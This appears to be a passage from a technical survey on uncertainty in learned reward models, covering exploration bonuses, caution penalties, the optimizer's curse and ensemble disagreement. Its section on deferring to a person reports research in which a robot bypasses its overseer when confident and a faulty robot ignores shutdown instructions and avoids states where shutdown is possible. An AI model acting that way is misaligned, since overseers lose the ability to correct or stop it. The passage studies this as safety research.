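REC also worked with a person instead of a scripted teacher. One annotator gave 1,000 usable answers, the whole process took under five hours, and the resulting policy flew loops on a real 220-gram drone. The annotator had designed the hand-written reward, yet their choices matched it on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. Results from scripted teachers may therefore not carry over to people.

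### Planning with three kinds of uncertainty

In *UBP2*, the bonus enters the choice of each action directly. The method trains separate ensembles to predict the reward, the next state, and the value, which is the total reward to expect after a plan ends. At each step, a planner samples hundreds of sequences of 7 or 11 actions and predicts where each would lead. A sequence's score is

Σₜ γᵗ (reward + λᵣ × reward uncertainty + λ_d × next-state uncertainty) + γᴴ (value + λ_q × value uncertainty),

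where H is the number of planned steps, γ gives later steps less weight, and the system tunes the three λ weights automatically. After refining the best sequences a few times, the planner carries out only the first action and then plans again. *UBP2* also favours questions with both a high predicted preference and high uncertainty. Once people have given all the answers in the budget, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy.

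On ten robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher, *UBP2* averaged a 76.1% success rate over the course of training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. The same planner with no bonuses and ordinary questions reached only 62.6%, so planning alone, which RUNE doesn't do, probably explains little of the gap.

| Part removed | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| Value uncertainty | 74.3 |
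| Next-state uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Rule for choosing questions | 69.3 |
| All four | 62.6 |

Removing reward uncertainty hardly changed the average. It lowered success at opening a drawer from 77.7% to 68.3% but raised success at opening a door from 70.7% to 84.5%. These results are compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that reward disagreement is more useful than disagreement about the next state. Each value model in *UBP2* learns from its own reward model's predictions, so disagreement about reward still reaches the planner through the value term. The experiment shows only that a separate reward bonus adds little when the other two are present.

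*UBP2* also proves that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the reward and next-state models are Gaussian processes whose uncertainty estimates reliably bound their errors, but the estimates from ensembles of neural networks aren't guaranteed to do this.

Designers who train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often rely on the randomness of the model's responses for exploration. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a more deliberate method that doesn't use an ensemble. The method fits the reward model to people's answers while also favouring reward models under which the best policy would score highly. This overestimates uncertain rewards, which encourages the language model to try uncertain responses. However, *General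 Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing exploration bonuses of this kind can do the opposite. They include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training, and can favour responses that the reference model was already likely to produce.

### Noisy answers and irrelevant places

A bonus for uncertainty could trap an agent wherever outcomes are random. For example, if an agent earns a bonus for prediction errors, a television showing random pictures can keep it watching forever, because it can never predict the next picture. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) addresses this problem by introducing a bonus for disagreement among models that predict the next observation. The models all learn to predict the average picture, so their disagreement fades.

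In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With enough examples, disagreement fell almost to zero for both, but the prediction error stayed higher for the 1. In a maze containing a television whose channel the agent could change, agents with the disagreement bonus did better than those with a bonus for prediction error. Without the television, the two kinds of agent did about equally well.

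This reply is weaker for reward models, which learn only when a person answers a query. If two neighbouring cells are equally good, the standard deviation of the estimated gap between them is 2/√n, which is 0.63 after ten answers and 0.2 after a hundred. So the bonus can keep drawing the agent to these cells for a long time.

Cheng and colleagues tested RUNE with a scripted teacher that gave wrong answers at five rates, up to 30%. Averaged over ten runs at each rate, RUNE did worse than plain PEBBLE on all six tasks. It succeeded at pressing a button 27% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, and at hammering 12% of the time, compared with 26%. *UBP2* measures reward uncertainty in a way that is meant to leave out this kind of noise, but its scripted teacher made no mistakes, so the experiments don't show whether the method helps when the teacher is sometimes wrong.

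The agent may also spend its time on places that are uncertain but irrelevant to the task. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mapped where a robot hand went while learning to lock a door. With RUNE, the hand did not noticeably explore the area around the lock, and it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 82% for PEBBLE. RUNE did better on average over six tasks, by 60% to 53%, but the two methods used different query rules. The paper made a cleaner comparison by adding RUNE's bonus to Meta-Reward-Net, a preference-learning method that already chose questions by disagreement. Average success rose from 54% to 70%, with gains on all six tasks, including the lock, so the bonus doesn't always distract the agent from the task.

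Ni and colleagues propose a bonus for states that are common in the clips people have compared but rare in the agent's own behaviour. Together with a new query rule, it raised PEBBLE's average success rate to 86%. The bonus helps an agent return to states that people have judged, but it doesn't help the agent discover others. In the corridor, it would be zero for cell 5, because no clip has shown that cell.

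If the agent collected clips by running the candidate policies of Lindner and colleagues, it could reach the frontier without going everywhere the reward models disagree. RUNE's formula can have a similar effect. With β at 0.5, a corridor cell with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0, so the agent would avoid it.

The bonus is also suitable only when visits are harmless, since an unlabelled lava cell can earn as much as an unlabelled goal. Designers can sometimes ensure this by exploring in simulation, as the drone's designers did. *UBP2* also tested the opposite policy of penalising uncertainty in the planner after training. Success rates fell on all four tasks tested, including from 77.7% to 30.8% for opening a drawer and from 86.2% to 51.0% for pressing a coffee machine's button. The paper suggests that its uncertainty estimates are useful for guiding exploration but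 do not reliably measure risk. However, these tasks contain no hazard like lava, so the agent had little to gain from caution.

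## The case for keeping the agent away from where the models disagree

Staying out of states that people have not judged helps the agent avoid lava. It also helps when no state is dangerous, because an agent that heads for the state with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated. The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency the optimizer's curse in 2006. The largest overestimates occur where the estimates are least certain.

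Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if every estimate is right on average, the chosen state's estimate is on average at least as high as its true reward. The chosen state has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best state's, while its true reward is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best state, whose error averages zero. When the states are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

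Now take a gridworld in which every cell is truly worth zero. Ten well-labelled inner cells have estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten frontier cells have estimates with a standard deviation of 1.0. The best inner estimate averages 0.31 and the best frontier estimate 1.54, so the agent almost always heads for the frontier. The simplest remedy is a caution penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate. If the reward models' disagreement matches the true size of the errors, the penalty has these effects:

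| Standard deviations subtracted | Best inner cell, average score | Best frontier cell, average score | Chance that the agent heads for the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.46 | 25% |

The two groups break even when the penalty is 1.54 standard deviations, the average overestimate for the best of ten cells. With thirty cells in each group, the penalty needed rises to about 2.04, so subtracting two standard deviations is no longer enough. A penalty that works in a small grid can therefore be too weak in a large one.

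The curse is weaker when the errors are correlated. If all ten frontier cells have the same unfamiliar floor colour and the model scores them by colour, their estimates share one error. The best frontier estimate then averages zero, and it exceeds the best inner estimate only 38% of the time.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight. If rewards typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, this halves the inner estimates and divides the frontier estimates by 26. When the prior is right, the chosen cell is no longer overestimated on average. But Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from, and for a reward model they would have to describe how people value places nobody has asked them about.

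Neither remedy is reliable if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, but whose best-looking option is worth nothing. Choosing that option moves the model away from the inputs on which it was accurate. A penalty on disagreement would help here only if the ensemble's other models made different mistakes.

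### Rules for caution

Instead of subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, an agent can score each state by the lowest reward that any model in the ensemble gives it. It can also draw N reward models at random and average their k lowest rewards. The table compares these rules for an ensemble of five, with k = 2 and N = 5.

| Cell | Members' rewards | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Worst member | Average of the two worst |
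|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Even spread | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| One high | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 2.4 | 0.80 | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One low | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −1.3 | 0.30 | −0.59 | −1.30 | −0.30 |

All three rules prefer the familiar cell to the one with an even spread and the one with a single low reward. They differ on the cell with a single high reward, which no member rates below the familiar one. Two of the rules choose this cell, but the rule that subtracts the standard deviation ranks it below the familiar one, because a high outlier raises the standard deviation as much as an equally extreme low one.

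Under the worst-member rule, one badly trained member can rule out a good state. The rule also becomes stricter as the ensemble grows, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. If the members' rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Averaging the k lowest of the N rewards lets the designer choose how cautious to be. Setting k = N gives the ordinary average, and lowering k relative to N moves the rule towards the worst case.

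### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues explain in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. Their robot starts from a reward that a designer wrote by hand, rather than one learned from human comparisons. The designer tested this reward in a gridworld with dirt, grass and a target, but the robot later has to cross a grid that also contains lava.

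The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. It assumes the designer chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the training grid. A candidate for the true reward is therefore plausible if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the written reward produced there. The training grid had no lava, so candidates that differ only in how they value lava are equally plausible, and the robot is very uncertain about lava.

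Suppose the route through the lava takes six steps, the route around it takes ten, and each step reduces the total reward by 0.1. Under five plausible reward functions, crossing the lava is worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average reward walks through the lava, for a total of −0.6 rather than −1.0 for going around. A robot that maximises the worst-case reward goes around, because the lava route could total −1.6.

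An agent can assume the worst case for the whole route or for each step separately. Suppose a route has one red and one blue cell, and one plausible reward gives red −1 and blue +1, while another gives red +1 and blue −1. The whole route is worth 0 under both, but taking the worst value at each step gives −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because their method draws a limited sample of plausible rewards. The step-by-step version works if each dangerous terrain gets a low value from at least one sampled reward, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sampled reward that gives every dangerous terrain a low value.

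The choice of zero point also matters, because shifting all of one candidate's rewards can change which candidate looks worst. If the designer measures every reward relative to one action, that action always scores zero, and the robot takes it unless another action is better under every candidate. The average behaviour in the training grid was the best of three reference points in these experiments, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

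In the test grids, 5% of the cells were lava. When the robot could directly detect each terrain type, it avoided the lava reliably. In a harder version, it had no lava detector and received 50 noisy numbers per cell. It still did well if the designer had fitted the reward to those raw numbers, but much worse if the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. With the classifier, the robot had to use the raw numbers to build a reward that reproduced the behaviour planned from the labels, and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

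*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combined cautious planning with questions to a simulated person in 12-by-12 gridworlds. Penalising variance with a weight of 1 worked better than using a weight of 100 or planning for the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The cautious agent took safe routes that earned much less while the reward was still uncertain, but this shortfall disappeared around when the questions had settled the reward. When later grids contained new features, the variance of the cautious agent's reward was at first almost half that of an agent maximising the average.

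### Learning when to ask for help

Avoiding lava is simple once the agent knows a way around it, but in many tasks the cautious action isn't obvious. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built an agent that works out how to be cautious without a designer marking any state or action as safe. They trained 2,000 neural networks, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples, to predict rewards in familiar situations. The rewards came from the environment rather than from human judgements.

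To plan for unfamiliar situations, the agent repeatedly draws N networks at random, calculates what its current policy would earn under each, and averages the rewards from the k networks with the lowest totals. It then calculates each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current policy under the averaged rewards. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret. Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this process approaches the best policy under this k-of-N rule, provided that the agent is uncertain only about the rewards and not about how its actions change the world.

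In one task, the agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh amounts to asking for help and always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing pictures. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, because the agent skips the help action if even one of the ten guesses looks better than 0.25.

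The most cautious agent used whichever of 20 networks predicted the lowest reward. When it planned for a whole set of pictures at once, it asked for help on 29% of clothing pictures and between 3% and 6% of letters. When it planned for each picture separately, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. Planning separately is much stricter because a network that predicts low rewards on average over thousands of pictures may still predict a high reward for a particular one. The letters the agent still tried to name tended to look like digits, such as "o" and "s". Caution did little harm on familiar digits, where every version of the agent named at least 96.9% correctly and the two most cautious asked for help less than 2% of the time.

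Another version had no help action. Naming a higher digit brought a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong, so naming a low digit was the careful choice. The cautious agents did this more often on unfamiliar pictures. When the experimenters added a help action that was worthwhile only if a signal was on, cautious agents used it much more than the others when the signal was on, and never when it was off.

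The cautious rules also depended on having enough training data. When the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise added to the rewards, the rules no longer led the agent to ask for help, because the networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that asking always earned a small reward. With 10% of the digits, the cautious rules had an even stronger effect than with all of them. A cautious rule needs at least one option that the models are confident about, and there is no such option when they have learned almost nothing.

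The last task was a gridworld in which a car drives along a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side. The car can change lanes, accelerate, brake or cruise, and its speed ranges from 0 to 3. It can see only two cells ahead, so at full speed it may hit an obstacle it could not have seen. It earns 1 for each cell of forward movement, loses 2 for each off-road cell and loses twice its speed for hitting an obstacle.

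During training, obstacles appeared only on the shoulders, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Under more cautious rules, the car drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. Cars that maximised the average reward nearly always drove at full speed. The training data didn't show the penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road, but some of the networks had generalised it from obstacles on the shoulders, and the cautious rules gave those networks more weight.

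This is good evidence that an ensemble can produce sensible caution in situations nobody labelled, but the tasks are small. The algorithm stores a separate policy for each state and evaluates it exactly, which is impossible in large environments. The ensemble is also far larger than the three or five reward models that most preference-learning systems use, and each of the digit experiments took about 50 hours of GPU time.

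### Routes that people have rarely compared

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied caution to rewards learned from comparisons in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. Their method, UA-PbRL, accounts for how often each recorded route has been compared. A route that wins 3 of 4 comparisons has the same observed success rate as one that wins 75 of 100, but its true rate is much less certain. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, the standard deviation of the estimated rate is 0.18 for the first route and 0.04 for the second.

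The method uses these counts to train a single reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each step. It then trains the policy to maximise the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. This is the limit of averaging the k worst of N as N grows with k/N fixed at 0.1.

In one gridworld, a short route passed through a noisy region, where a random action replaced the agent's chosen one 10% of the time, and a longer route avoided it. Simulated labels favoured the short route 60% of the time. The random moves made journeys through the noisy region more varied, so any particular journey was compared less often. The learned reward was about −0.05 per cell on most of the long route, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and close to zero in the noisy region, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The cautious agent took the long route even though the labels mildly favoured the short one.

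When Xu and colleagues strengthened this preference to 70% and 80%, the gap between the mean rewards grew, but the gap between the variances stayed about the same. This suggests that the variance depends more on the number of comparisons than on how strongly the labels favoured a route.

They also tested the method in three continuous mazes, where the agent moves a ball to a target and random disturbances affect part of each maze. Two of the alternatives each used an ensemble of five reward models, one with ordinary planning and the other with cautious planning. The figures are averages over four training runs of 100 episodes each.

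| Maze | Method | Mean reward | Mean reward, worst tenth of episodes | Steps in the noisy region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble | 40.7 | −60.0 | 266 |
| 1 | Cautious ensemble | 25.0 | −60.0 | 172 |
| 1 | UA-PbRL | 32.6 | −16.6 | 86 |
| 2 | Ensemble | 64.0 | 43.0 | 126 |
| 2 | Cautious ensemble | 65.8 | 48.3 | 98 |
| 2 | UA-PbRL | 65.4 | 53.1 | 5 |
| 3 | Ensemble | 68.6 | 41.8 | 107 |
| 3 | Cautious ensemble | 67.7 | 19.2 | 54 |
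| 3 | UA-PbRL | 70.3 | 48.9 | 28 |

Cautious planning with an ensemble reduced the time in the noisy region in all three mazes, but it didn't consistently improve the worst episodes. UA-PbRL did better on both measures. The differences in reward are uncertain because the results varied a lot between runs. In the first maze, the standard deviation of UA-PbRL's score on the worst tenth of episodes was 58.9.

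A cautious agent would avoid the noisy region even if it knew the reward perfectly, because the disturbances there make the outcome risky. Xu and colleagues partly separated this effect from that of uncertainty in the labels in tests with simulated robots. When they replaced the comparison counts with the same uniform prior for every route but kept the cautious planning, a four-legged robot spent 44 steps in the noisy region instead of 22, and a swimming robot spent 252 instead of 114. Uncertainty in the labels seems to account for a good part of the avoidance.

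Caution also lowered the four-legged robot's average reward, which was −1,896 with UA-PbRL and −1,583 with a method that ignored uncertainty in the labels. In the worst tenth of episodes, though, UA-PbRL averaged −2,215, compared with −2,922 for the other method. Designers also apply caution penalties to language models, mainly to prevent overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the outputs have stopped getting closer to what people want.

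### Deferring to a person

An uncertain agent can also stop and let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice with a robot that doesn't know U, the value of its action to a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

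A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which on average is at least as good as acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

The advantage depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose its estimate of U is normally distributed with a mean of 1. The table shows how much the robot expects to gain by waiting instead of acting, with a person who always chooses correctly and with one who chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

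| Standard deviation of U | Gain from waiting, faultless person | Gain from waiting, person wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.05 |

The robot has less reason to wait for the person as it becomes more certain about what they want. Once it expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than their corrections do good, it does better by bypassing the person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when people have limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

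In a gridworld, disagreement between reward models could supply this uncertainty, so the agent would wait for a person at the frontier and act by itself in well-labelled cells. But designers can't make an agent safe just by exaggerating its uncertainty. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself.

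The argument fails more seriously if the robot is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot has to infer it from the person's instructions. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus.

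When θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but the faulty robot calculates its value as 54. It ignores an instruction to shut down because it calculates that the risky action is best whatever the instruction implies about θ. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average is negative no matter what the person does.

Programming the robot to obey every shutdown instruction raises the achievable average to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the state where shutdown is possible, it does. The robot is uncertain about θ throughout, but never about the sign. An ensemble has the same weakness if all its members have learned the same wrong rule, because they then agree and the agent has no reason to defer.

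### The cost of caution

A cautious agent may never find out that an unfamiliar state is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their lava-avoiding robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". In the corridor used to illustrate exploration bonuses, subtracting half the standard deviation instead of adding it lowers cell 1's score from 0.40 to 0.20 and the unrated cell 5's score from 0.50 to −0.50. The agent therefore stays in cell 1, which is worth about 0.3, even if people would rate cell 5 at 0.8. Because it never visits cell 5, nobody rates that cell, and neither the disagreement nor the penalty there falls.

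Liampas calls the general problem "blindness to success" and points out that, with a very large penalty on uncertainty, an agent might choose an action it knows to be harmful because the outcome is certain and every useful action is uncertain. The fall in *UBP2*'s success rates when its planner penalised uncertainty is a milder case.

Defenders of caution can reply that wrongly entering a cell can be much worse than wrongly avoiding one. An agent that avoids cell 5 forgoes 0.5 per episode, and people can correct the mistake later, whereas entering lava may destroy the robot. An agent with accurate probabilities would not need a penalty to account for this. If an unfamiliar cell had a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000, its average value would be about −9, so maximising the average would keep the agent away. But an ensemble of five cannot represent a 1% chance,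 and its members' random starting functions usually make an unlabelled cell as likely to look good as bad. A caution penalty is therefore a crude substitute for the information the ensemble lacks about how bad unfamiliar states can be.

The agent can also let a person try unfamiliar things first. michaelcohen (2020) describes such an agent, developed with Marcus Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent considers many possible models of how the world works and produces rewards. Starting with the most probable, it collects models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. At each step, it compares this worst-case reward with an estimate of the reward a human mentor would get, and usually hands control to the mentor if that estimate is higher.

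In the corridor, the mentor could walk to cell 5. If the rewards there were good, the agent's worst-case estimate for that cell would rise until the agent was willing to go there itself. michaelcohen reports proofs that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the chance of the agent asking for help falls towards zero. If β is high enough, the agent is also very unlikely ever to directly cause a given kind of event that hasn't happened before. This holds even for disasters that nobody has formally defined, as long as there is a known limit on how complex the definition would be.

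These proofs assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right, which would exclude mistakes like Carey's sign error. The design also requires far too much computation to run, and an agent cautious enough to be safe might never become much better than its mentor. Rohin Shah, commenting on the proposal, doubts that a method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI if it doesn't depend on knowing what people value.

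## Whether disagreement tracks error

An agent that asks people about, explores or avoids states where its reward models disagree assumes that they disagree most where the learned reward is most wrong. This assumption can fail because the models learn from the same judgements, usually have the same architecture and, for language models, often start from the same pretrained network. They can therefore all make the same errors, in which case the agent asks about, explores or avoids the wrong states.

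The assumption has two links: error must be larger where labels are few, and disagreement must rise with error.

### The error that members share

Let r*(s) be the reward that correctly describes what people want in state s. Then

average of (rₖ(s) − r*(s))² = average of (rₖ(s) − m(s))² + (m(s) − r*(s))².

The left-hand side is the squared error of a typical member. Disagreement measures only the first term on the right, which is the variance between members. The second term is the squared bias they share.

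Suppose people have labelled many orange goal cells in a grid, but one lava cell of the same orange is unlabelled. The table compares the lava cell with a far corner that is also unlabelled.

| Cell | True reward | Members' rewards | Variance | Squared shared bias | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange lava | −1 | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 0.0002 | 4 | 4.0002 |
| Far corner | 0 | −1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

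The standard deviation is 50 times as large in the corner as at the lava, but the squared error is only an eighth as large. A query rule would select queries about the corner, an exploration bonus would send the agent there, and a caution penalty would not stop it from walking into the lava.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the members' rewards can reveal the part of the error that all members share. Adding any amount to a state's true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the members' rewards unchanged. Five rewards close to 1 are therefore equally compatible with a goal and with lava. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's answer, or a further assumption.

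Adding members helps little if their errors are correlated. With K members and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the average is as reliable as that of K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent members. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 1.9, and no number is equivalent to more than 2. The expected variance between members is proportional to 1 − ρ, so a higher correlation lowers the uncertainty estimated from disagreement while making the average less reliable.

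One remedy is to build the ensemble from different kinds of model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured the correlation between language models' errors on reasoning problems and found it was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. If reward models' errors were similarly correlated, even an ensemble drawn from an unlimited number of families would be equivalent to only about two independent models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

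*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) split the uncertainty due to limited knowledge into a part from the choice of data and a part from randomness in training. The second part appeared to be larger, and an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds captures it, which gives some support to the use of ensembles. But both parts are variance, so the result doesn't answer the objection about bias. In an example from *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, a penalty on complexity kept an ensemble from fitting the true function in one region. The members agreed there, and their estimates of the noise in the data included their shared error, although the data contained almost no noise.

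### Whether error is larger where labels are few

A learned reward can be badly wrong in states that the agent trained alongside it rarely visits, and that agent's performance won't reveal the errors. To check for such errors, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze the learned reward, trained new agents on it from scratch and scored them with the true reward (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023).

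Their first test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The experimenters kept the number of comparisons from a simulated annotator at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent trained alongside the reward model. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse on average, with 50 new agents per setting. After eight million training steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, whereas after one million they covered good and bad running more evenly.

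Here the region with few labels is near where an agent starts. A new agent moves clumsily at first, and the reward model that learned mostly from good running had few labels for clumsy movement. McKinney and colleagues suspect that it therefore guided new agents poorly. The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so what the labels covered is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not measure the reward's error clip by clip.

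The second test was a 20-by-20 gridworld split in half by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the "inside" half. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few labelled clips showed the outside half. Some reward models then gave outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. When the reward came from a single network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. When the reward was the mean of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original, across 20 seeds.

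The optimizer's curse can explain both results. The outside half has nearly 200 cells. If their errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error would average about 2.7 for one network and 1.2 for the mean of five. Averaging cancels only errors the members don't share, so the members probably disagreed about the cells whose rewards the single networks had overestimated. This is indirect evidence for both links in a small gridworld, where each network trained from scratch and received every cell as a separate input.

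However, errors in the learned reward don't always affect behaviour. In a ten-by-ten grid with the start in one bottom corner and the goal in the other, the new agents did slightly better than the originals, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one after about 400,000 steps of practice. The errors were apparently in places where they did not change the best route.

Error can also be large where labels are plentiful. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and produced a model that copied the articles' opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed annotators who were short of time and favoured copies because they were easy to check for accuracy. More labels of the same kind would have increased agreement within an ensemble without reducing its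 error.

### Whether disagreement rises with error

Clarke's test with copied clips showed that reward models disagree less about a question people have just answered. This is a much weaker property than disagreeing more where the reward is wrong. Gleave and Irving tested the stronger property on language models. They made several copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. Each copy's training gave double weight to a random half of the comparisons and ignored the rest.

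They first used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, scoring random batches of 16 and taking the highest-scoring comparison from each. They tried three scoring rules. One favoured comparisons where the ensemble's prediction was closest to 50–50, another favoured those where the members' predictions varied most, and a third followed the preferences of a randomly chosen member. Over five runs, none of the rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

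The query rules could have been at fault, or the comparisons could all have been about equally informative. To examine the disagreement itself, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human judgements and treated its predictions as the truth. They used it to label data for a new ensemble, so they knew the exact probability of every answer. They then ranked comparisons by the ensemble's error and by its disagreement. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so they concluded that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

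Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble members were too alike because all of them started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer labels because it keeps each model close to its starting point, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several models separately, but did not test this.

A correlation of 0.36 can arise even when an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are perfect. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half of the comparisons and 2 on the other half, and the ensemble estimates both correctly. A comparison from the uncertain half then has a larger error than one from the certain half only 70% of the time, because a prediction can be close to the truth by luck. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and size of error is 0.35. Gleave and Irving's figures are therefore compatible with perfect estimates, if the real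 uncertainty varies only about twofold between comparisons, but also with a large bias shared across the ensemble. Their experiment is good evidence that disagreement was a poor guide to error on individual comparisons in this task, but weak evidence about why.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, had better results with only three members, although these too started from one pretrained model. They measured disagreement as the largest gap between any two members' rewards. Disagreement was much higher for arithmetic, their stand-in for unfamiliar material, than for text like the training data. They also scored responses to 2,000 held-out prompts. After they removed the uncertain responses, the reward models were more accurate on those that remained.

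These findings are consistent with Gleave and Irving's, because Lou and colleagues compared groups of responses, and luck averages out within a group. In the twofold example, discarding the uncertain half of the comparisons would reduce the average error by a third, even though the rank correlation is only 0.35. Disagreement can therefore help filter a large batch even when it is nearly useless for picking the best question out of sixteen. The arithmetic test is easy, though, because arithmetic is obviously different from ordinary conversation, whereas an agent usually leaves the labelled region more gradually.

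### Comparing ways to measure uncertainty

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate uncertainty in language reward models.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 20 networks on top of a shared model | Fixed |
| Adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to the model's layers | Adjusted separately for each member |
| Dropout | 20 random ways of switching off inputs to the final layer | Fine-tuned |
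| Bayesian linear layer | A formula based on how much the training data resemble the new input | Fixed |

Each method gives a response a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Ideally, a method is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Sceptics expect confident mistakes when ensemble members make the same errors.

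The comparison combines these outcomes into one score. If w is the share of correct predictions, C the share that are confident and correct, and M the share that are confident and mistaken, the score is

C / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − M / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

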